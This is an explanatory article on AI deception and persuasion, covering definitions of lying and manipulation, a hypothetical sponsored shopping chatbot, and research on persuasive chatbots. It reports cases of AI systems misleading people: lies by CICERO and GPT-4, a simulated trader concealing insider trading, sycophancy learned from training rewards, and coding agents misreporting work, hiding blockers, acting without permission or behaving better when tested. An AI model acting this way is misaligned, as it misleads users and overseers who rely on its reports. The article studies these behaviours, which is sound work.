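# Can AI Deceive People, and Does Honesty with Oneself Protect Against It?

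## What counts as deception, manipulation and self-deception?

Deception by artificial intelligence (AI), a topic in AI safety and the philosophy of technology, concerns systems that lead people to believe false things or steer their choices in ways they would reject if they understood what was happening. Much of the current concern is about chatbots, conversational programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of human writing. People ask chatbots for facts, advice and help with shopping, and a slanted answer reads as fluently as a sound one. Many proposed remedies concern the machines or the law. Another proposal is that users can partly protect themselves by being honest with themselves about what they know, what they want to be true and how others can sway them, because this gives a manipulator less to exploit.

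Whether that is right depends partly on what the manipulator is doing, and the everyday words for it are imprecise. Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's chatbot which headphones to buy for long flights. The chatbot praises a pair whose maker pays the retailer a commission on every sale, and the shopper buys it.

### From honest mistake to open persuasion

Perhaps the chatbot said the battery lasts 40 hours when it lasts 25, because an old product page had the wrong number. The shopper now believes something false, but this is an honest mistake because the sponsorship did not cause it. The chatbot would have made the same error about a rival pair.

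A human sales assistant who knows the figure is 25 and says 40 is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie in this sense can turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is sure the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, but he has not deceived the guards about the hiding place, because deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief.

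A person can also deceive without saying anything false. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. She had gone on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter. The chatbot palters if it mentions that the sponsored headphones won a comfort award but leaves out that a competitor won a more respected award.

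Manipulation is influence that works by getting around a person's judgement, often while hiding its aim, and it too can use true statements. The chatbot might dwell on how wretched the shopper felt after the last flight, or keep repeating that the discount ends in ten minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, but none of these fits every clear case. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would exclude nagging and guilt trips, which the target usually notices, so the definition above says only that it often hides its aim. Requiring a trick would exclude some peer pressure. Counting every non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to an interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulative.

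Persuasion is the broadest of these terms and covers any attempt to change beliefs or choices through communication, honest or not. In open persuasion, the honest form, the chatbot would tell the shopper that the maker pays for the recommendation before arguing for the headphones. The shopper may still buy a poor pair, but knows whose interests are behind the advice and can discount it.

### Three accounts of deception by a machine

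Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This definition is hard to apply to language models, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these models have beliefs or intentions at all. Philosophers disputed whether deception must be intentional long before chatbots existed. In one example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived Paul inadvertently, while others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and say that she merely misled him. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) avoids this dispute by defining behaviour as deceptive if its function is to mislead, which also covers deception by animals and plants.

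Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, take a similar approach to machines. They define deception as a regular pattern in which a system's output leaves people with false beliefs, and those beliefs serve some end other than the truth. The outdated battery figure does not qualify, because it is a stray error that serves no end. But suppose the retailer trained the chatbot by rewarding it for commission sales, and over thousands of conversations it overstates the battery life of sponsored headphones only. That would be deception by their definition, even if nobody at the retailer asked for it. The evidence has to come from many conversations, because one transcript cannot show a pattern. Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that some current systems have beliefs and goals, but their definition does not depend on those arguments. They point out that even a critic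 who thinks a language model only plays roles can ask whether it has learned to play deceptive ones.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept the requirement of intent and tried to make it testable. Their account comes from game theory, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it as three conditions in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. They define belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome makes its action worth choosing, so that it would be content to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

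A small war game shows how this works. One side is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only that side knows which. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak side. The side earns 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is standing firm if strong and retreating if weak. A weak side that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and earns 1 point. If it stands firm, the opponent holds off, because nine in ten sides that stand firm are strong. The weak side then earns 2 points, so it bluffs. The bluff is intentional if the weak side would act differently when bluffing made no difference to the attack. If no attack would come either way, it would earn 3 points by retreating and only 2 by standing firm, so it would retreat. It therefore bluffs only to prevent the attack, which meets the conditions for deception.

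Engineers could put the chatbot through the same tests. Suppose it has convinced a shopper that the sponsored headphones have the longest battery life. The engineers first change the battery life on the specification sheet that the chatbot reads. If it makes the claim just as firmly whether the sheet lists 25 hours or 40, it does not believe the claim in the required sense, because the facts make no difference to what it writes. Then they make the purchase certain in advance. If the chatbot now gives the accurate figure, it was inflating the figure to get the purchase, and it has deceived the shopper. If it still gives the inflated figure, this test gives no ground for calling it deception, although the shopper is just as misinformed. A deployed chatbot is far more complicated than a one-move game. Sahbane and colleagues checked every possible setting of their toy games, which they say might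 become intractable in larger problems. In follow-up work in 2024, however, Ward and others used a formal definition of intention to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation by their effect on the person addressed, without reference to the machine's mental states. On this account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has had all the publicly available information that bears on the question and enough time to think it over. A statement is manipulative if it does the same to her choices.

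The shopper might start out 30 per cent confident that the sponsored headphones are the best buy, and reading every published review would bring her to 40 per cent. A chatbot that moves her to 45 per cent has not deceived her, because she is now 5 points from where the reviews would leave her instead of 10. A chatbot that moves her to 80 per cent has deceived her, because she is now 40 points away, even though it pushed her in the right direction and may have said nothing false. On this account, citing the comfort award without the rival award, or giving the outdated battery figure, is deceptive if it leaves her further from 40 per cent than she started.

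Tarsney rejects the simpler test of measuring a statement against the truth because it would excuse well-meant deceit. For example, a system could hide evidence about vaccine side effects to promote the well-grounded belief that vaccines are generally safe. The semi-ideal standard deliberately assumes only that the person has the material and the time, not that she reasons well, so researchers can approximate the conditions with real people and see what they conclude. Doing that properly for even one model would take people thousands of hours.

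### Does the machine's mind matter?

The accounts disagree about the outdated battery figure, and Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, uses a similar case to argue against Tarsney. A language model has picked up from internet forums the false idea that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as proof. The statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition because the user would have concluded otherwise with all the information to hand, yet the model has only passed on its own error. Thormann wants to reserve "strategic deception" for systems with internal states that function as beliefs and desires, including something like a desire that the other party believe a falsehood. On this account, even a thermostat has states that function as beliefs and desires, but it cannot deceive because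 it cannot represent what anybody believes. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, make a similar distinction based on behaviour. A strategically deceptive system can produce the truth when it has an incentive to, and it produces falsehoods selectively, when they are to its advantage.

Tarsney answers that a system that can talk consumers into harmful purchases is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. This seems right for the shopper, who has the wrong headphones either way, but it is not enough for whoever has to fix the chatbot. Correcting the product page fixes an honest error, but a chatbot that has learned to sell by misleading may well find another way to mislead once someone removes the false number. Thormann adds that a system that keeps track of what its listener believes is more dangerous because it can tailor its falsehoods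 to that listener.

Intent also matters for blame, and it is hard to apply to machines. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility that a system could manipulate people without anyone, designer or deployer, intending it. Under a definition that requires intent, no one would have deceived the shopper, even though the shopper was left with a false belief and the retailer earned a commission. Park and colleagues' approach avoids that result without counting honest mistakes as deception. In short, deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of something other than the truth, and whether it also requires intent remains in dispute.

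### Banal deception

The false beliefs discussed so far have been about headphones, but the media scholar Simone Natale is more interested in what people believe about the machine. In *Deceitful Media*, Natale (2021) uses the term "banal deception" for deceptive mechanisms that are built into a technology and help it become part of everyday life. They are so ordinary that users rarely remark on them or think of them as deception, and they are useful because a device is easy to use when people can talk to it like a person. Users also imagine a personality behind a bare voice or a line of text. Designers plan for this, which is why Natale prefers "deception" to "illusion".

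Suppose the retailer names its chatbot Ellie and gives it typing dots and a warm manner. The shopper knows that Ellie is software and would say so if anyone asked. She still thanks Ellie, and feels slightly rude closing the window without taking the advice.

Natale anticipates the complaint that this stretches the concept of deception to cover ordinary perception, and replies that deception is a spectrum with fraud at one end and these mild cases at the other. The complaint still has some force, because a shopper who thanks a program may hold no false belief. She does hold one if the friendly manner leads her to trust Ellie as she would a disinterested friend, and Natale also holds that whether such effects are acceptable depends on their outcome.

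Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply the idea to current chatbots. Earlier research on deceptive design dealt with "dark patterns", visible interface tricks that push users into choices they did not intend. Narwane et al. argue that a chatbot misleads through the conversation itself, that the effect builds up over time, and that users contribute to it by bringing the social expectations that make the machine seem human. They concede that calling users complicit may sound harsh, but reply that people can withdraw a contribution once they know they are making it. This is a position paper with no experiment, so it gives a reason to look for a defence in the user but no evidence that one works.

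### Self-deception and the weight of evidence

Self-deception is holding a false belief against the evidence because of a wish or an emotion. Philosophers dispute almost everything else about it, including whether people do it intentionally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). Seeing a person in a chatbot is not self-deception if it comes only from habit.

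Self-deception is a particular problem for Tarsney's definition. A shopper might be so set on expensive headphones that she would still think them the best buy after reading every bad review. A chatbot that encourages this belief moves her towards the belief she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, so by Tarsney's definition it does not deceive her. Park and colleagues could still call it deception, because her belief is false and the chatbot's pattern of encouraging such beliefs serves sales.

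How far the chatbot's praise ought to move anyone is a separate matter, and it has a standard measure. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the shopper initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the sponsored headphones are the best buy, which is odds of 1 to 4. An independent reviewer praises 80 per cent of products that are the best buy and 20 per cent of those that are not, so the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's praise is 80/20, or 4. If the reviewer praises the headphones, the shopper's odds should rise to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent.

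Ellie, the sponsored chatbot, praises the headphones in 90 per cent of cases where they are the best buy and in 75 per cent of cases where they are not. The praise therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/75, or 1.2. It raises the odds that the headphones are the best buy from 0.25 to 0.3, a probability of about 23 per cent. If the chatbot praised them every time, the ratio would be 1 and the shopper should not change her estimate. A shopper who takes Ellie for an independent reviewer will put the probability at 50 per cent when the evidence supports 23, even if every sentence she read about the headphones was true.

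## Have AI systems misled people, and why does it happen?

AI systems have misled people in experiments, in games and in ordinary use. Sometimes a person told the system to mislead, and sometimes it did so without being told, after training that rewarded answers that pleased people or won games. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser, have also made false statements that helped them complete a task.

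### When a person gives the instruction

A company that deploys a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. The retailer could use Ellie's system prompt to tell it to put sponsored headphones first and never mention the commission. Developers train models to follow such instructions, so Ellie could write an answer that fits both the instruction and the shopper's question without any malfunction. Ellie would then have a hidden objective, a goal that its user does not know about, but the retailer would be the one deceiving the shopper.

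Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments without disclosing that AI had written them, and some claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. They had also falsely told the model that the forum's users had consented to the study. The researchers had arranged for forum members to be misled about who was arguing with them.

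### When training rewards pleasing or winning

Nobody has to ask for deception if the training process pays for it. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

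P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Truth enters this process only through the raters.

In a hypothetical example, raters compare a confident false answer from Ellie with a hesitant true one. Those who do not check the facts prefer the false answer 80 per cent of the time, and those who do check prefer it 10 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the raters check, the false answer wins 66 per cent of the comparisons (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 80) and scores about 0.66 higher than the true one, so training pushes Ellie towards it. The true answer would come out ahead only if more than 43 per cent of the raters checked.

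Wen and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. Although nobody had set out to make the models misleading, the training made them better at convincing people that their answers were right without making them more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

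The same pressure has affected a product in public use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

Rewards for winning can have a similar effect, and the case of CICERO made this widely known. Researchers at Meta built it in 2022 to win against people at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, and human players routinely betray each other. CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once.

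On each turn, CICERO predicted what the other players would do, chose target moves for itself and the player it was addressing, and wrote a message to match. Meta's team tried to make it largely honest by training it on messages that matched their writers' later moves. But nothing in the design made it keep an earlier promise if its plan changed. The team also added a filter to block messages that would weaken CICERO's position, such as one warning a player of its planned attack.

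Park and colleagues found in the game records that CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed it. Park and colleagues point out that a change of mind cannot explain this, because CICERO made the plan with Germany before it reassured England. In another game, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it wrote that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That lie did little to help it win, and probably came from imitating the human players in its training data.

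Lying may not have contributed much to CICERO's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between CICERO and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). CICERO usually outplayed them through strategy, but it was comparatively poor at deceiving and persuading.

### When a false statement helps with the task

GPT-4 told its most famous lie before its release in March 2023. OpenAI had given early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC's researchers were testing whether the model could gather resources and act on its own, and they gave it the task of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot.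 The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

Many retellings understate the researchers' role. They proposed using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, but they did not tell it to lie. The model came up with the excuse about its eyesight on its own.

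In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a simulation where GPT-4 acted as a stock trader for a struggling firm whose management disapproved of insider trading. A simulated colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often bought the shares and then consistently gave its manager another reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to hide anything.

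In each case, a person gives an agent a goal and the agent runs into an obstacle. Telling the truth ("I am a program", "the tool failed") would end the attempt or make the work look incomplete, while a false statement lets the agent carry on or appear to have finished. If developers reward finished tasks more reliably than they penalise false reports, training makes false reports more likely. This explanation overlaps with the one about rewards for pleasing people, because an observer usually cannot tell whether an agent that reports a failed job as done has learned to satisfy the user or to complete the task by any means.

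### What developers measured in 2026

Developers now test for this directly, mostly in models that write code. OpenAI (2026) describes two such tests in the system card, or safety report, for its model GPT-6 Astra. One gives the model coding tasks and measures how often its final message misrepresents the work, for example by claiming that the model ran checks that it did not, had access to a tool it lacked, or was still working in the background. The other gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but without a working search tool, and measures how often the final message fails to mention that search was unavailable.

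At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed the search test ten times as often. Users can't tell from these ratios how often to expect a false report, since a fourfold improvement could be from 40 per cent to 10 or from 4 per cent to 1. Even the absolute rates would not match everyday use, because OpenAI picked coding tasks likely to draw out dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products. OpenAI measures factual errors separately, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. This is useful because a model can become more accurate about the world without becoming more honest about its own work.

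Anthropic runs a comparable test on its Claude models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 summarised coding work dishonestly 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 was released in June 2026 and is a predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Fable 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception, as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. These figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because they set their models different tasks.

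Progress has not been steady. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but then abandoned it. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive, in that it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision that day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Large developers rarely drop a release on safety grounds, and false reports to users were part of the reason OpenAI did so.

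Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". According to the company's summary of the results, which Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline from the technology site The New Stack saying the model is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and rightly complains that the headline doesn't say what the model is being compared with. OpenAI withheld one model partly because of deception, then released another that did worse than its predecessor on a closely related measure. That may be defensible if the difference was small, but it shows that newer models are not necessarily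 more candid.

These figures would not pick up Ellie's slant towards the sponsored headphones, because they cover only what an agent says about its own work, which testers can check against a log. A shopper cannot infer from a 4.6 per cent rate of dishonest code summaries that a chatbot will give balanced advice about headphones. Slanted advice is harder to score because every sentence in it may be true. Anthropic's definition of honesty does rule out creating false impressions through framing, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

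### What users say they have noticed

Another way to find out how often chatbots mislead people is to ask users. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12. They applied Natale's term "banal deception" to any false, inaccurate or misleading answer. Participants most often reported oversimplified and outdated answers. They said they became more cautious after encountering misleading answers, but that their trust grew again when they saw advantages in using ChatGPT. Their views on who was responsible varied with their education and how often they had encountered such answers.

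Most of this is not deception by the definition used here. The outdated battery figure was an honest mistake, but the survey would have counted it. Like any questionnaire, the survey also could capture only the misleading answers people noticed, so it would have missed successful paltering. The study does show that people adjust their trust when they notice a problem, so it matters whether they notice.

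### How much of it is role-play or error?

Sceptics think researchers have made too much of cases like these. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a character. Human writing is full of characters who lie, so a chatbot may play a liar when the scene seems to call for one, without having any aim of its own. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals, and that AI researchers risk doing the same.

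The objection is strong for simulations that the model recognizes as simulations. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, testers had Claude Fable 5 run a simulated business, and it lied and colluded on prices. It also wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. The customers were indeed simulated, and no person ended up with a false belief. However, the model refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. They speculate that its limits depended on how easily someone could detect each act, not how much harm it would do, but they warn against reading too much into one test.

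A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. Sceptics can reasonably discount dramatic lies told in artificial settings, but low rates of deception in those settings are less reassuring for the same reason.

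GPT-4 misled a real TaskRabbit worker, and its written reasoning makes a simple error unlikely. But this was one conversation, and researchers helped along the way. CICERO also made false promises to real people, who did not know they were playing a machine. But Diplomacy players expect lies from each other, so the case is weak evidence of how a chatbot will treat someone who asks it for advice. The AI trader in the simulated office deceived no real person, and its lie may partly come from the many stories about insider trading in its training data.

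The GPT-4o update is harder to dismiss as role-play, because it flattered ordinary users who had not asked it to play a role, and OpenAI itself connected the flattery to the rewards used in training. Role-play is also a weak defence of the Reddit experiment. The model may have been playing a trauma counsellor, but the people reading its comments did not know it was playing a role.

The objection is weakest for misreported work, because the user asks for a piece of work and an account of it, not for a character. The problem has appeared in multiple models from two companies. Some of these misreports are surely errors, since a model can lose track of what it has done over a long task, but error doesn't explain why a model would leave out an obstacle it had identified. It is still unclear whether such reports meet definitions of deception that require intent. The test that Ward and colleagues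 proposed would require researchers to guarantee that the user would accept the work regardless of the report, then check whether the model reported the failure. Park and colleagues' definition would not require that experiment.

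## How much can a persuasive AI change what people believe and do?

One conversation with a chatbot trying to persuade people can shift their political views by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than champion debaters manage. Chatbots can also talk people out of correct answers. But most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers paid people to have a conversation and measured their opinions within minutes of it. When researchers hid political arguments in people's everyday chatbot use for eight weeks, opinions barely changed.

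In most of the political experiments, researchers gave the AI a side to argue and let it choose its claims. This is unrestricted persuasion, since the AI could say false things but did not have to. In the deception experiments, researchers told the AI to argue for something false, use misleading tactics or pursue a hidden objective.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect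 of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points in conversation, while a 200-word message it had written shifted them by 6. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points.

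The researchers also built a reward model that scored replies by how persuasive they were likely to be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to open-source models' 7.3-point persuasive effect, and it made a small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. People with modest resources could therefore build their own persuasive chatbot.

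Tailoring arguments to the individual had surprisingly little effect, adding 0.4 points on average and no more than 1 point with any method. Some models received participants' initial views and their reasons for holding them, and others had also learned from details such as age, gender and party. These results are only weak evidence about advertising aimed at particular personality types.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to participants' moral values and deep canvassing, a technique built on sympathetic listening and shared experiences, were both less effective than the simple instruction.

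The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another language model, and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to supply facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who disagreed at the start, and that 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

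The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the arguments worked. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade significantly better. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An AI defending a true position may also have little need for false claims. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders defending a true position made false statements 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for human persuaders. Most of the AI persuaders' false statements were a wrong detail in an otherwise correct argument.

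### Contests with expert humans

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Three of the experiments concerned ten positions on UK policy, and the comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

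| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Chosen from 1,154 entrants over four rounds | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
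| The same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying its methods | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to supply information | About 13 |

The best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the issues themselves. Yet in the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

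The coaching let debaters reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but gifts this small are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a large donation.

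### Why more information persuades

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

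The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, and these ratings fell by almost twice as much as those for enjoyment or feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. In the 2025 experiments, too, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

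This is good evidence that volume matters, because the researchers assigned people at random to the limited or unlimited AI. But the limits changed the speed, the length and the number of claims together, so it's unclear which of these matters. It's also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

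It would be a mistake to infer that a position is right from the number of claims an AI makes for it. If the AI can produce 37 claims for whichever side it is given, it is about as likely to produce that many when the position is wrong as when it is right (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The claims themselves may still be good evidence, but someone has to check them, and participants were poor at this. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

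### Arguing for the wrong answer

Political positions are rarely true or false, so these contests can't show how often an AI leaves people with a false belief. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead used quiz questions with two possible answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for success. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

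People working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. This rose to 82 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent. Deceptive arguments from Claude lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as deceptive arguments from humans. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points compared with people working alone.

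Claude began with a lead of about 13 percentage points over human persuaders in how often people chose the answer it argued for, but the lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had once stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed it 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that people discount an adviser they have caught giving a wrong answer. They can only catch it if they are already sure of the right one, and a shopper asking a chatbot about headphones usually isn't.

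Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by using words that sound certain, such as "completely" and "totally". But Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer such words than humans did in the contests on UK policy and still won. Sounding certain may matter more in a short exchange about a quiz question than in a policy argument with dozens of claims.

### False explanations and misleading tactics

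A chatbot can also mislead by explaining why something false is true. In Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a "true" or "false" label, and others also saw an explanation. The AI's verdict was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong.

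A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that people's ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after deceptive explanations than without feedback. The explanations came from GPT-3, which is very old by current standards, but the researchers selected its better ones.

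Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be because ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction, rather than because lies are inherently more convincing. For example, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down by 3 after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations for false headlines worked less well when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons.

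*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight tactics: fabricated or selective data, false authorities, logical fallacies, changing the subject, exploiting uncertainty, emotional appeals, appeals to what most people think, and loaded framing. The study randomly assigned 602 people to read arguments by Claude that used one of these tactics, a mixture of three, or only facts. Each person read ten arguments on topics such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars, five that agreed with their existing view and five that opposed it.

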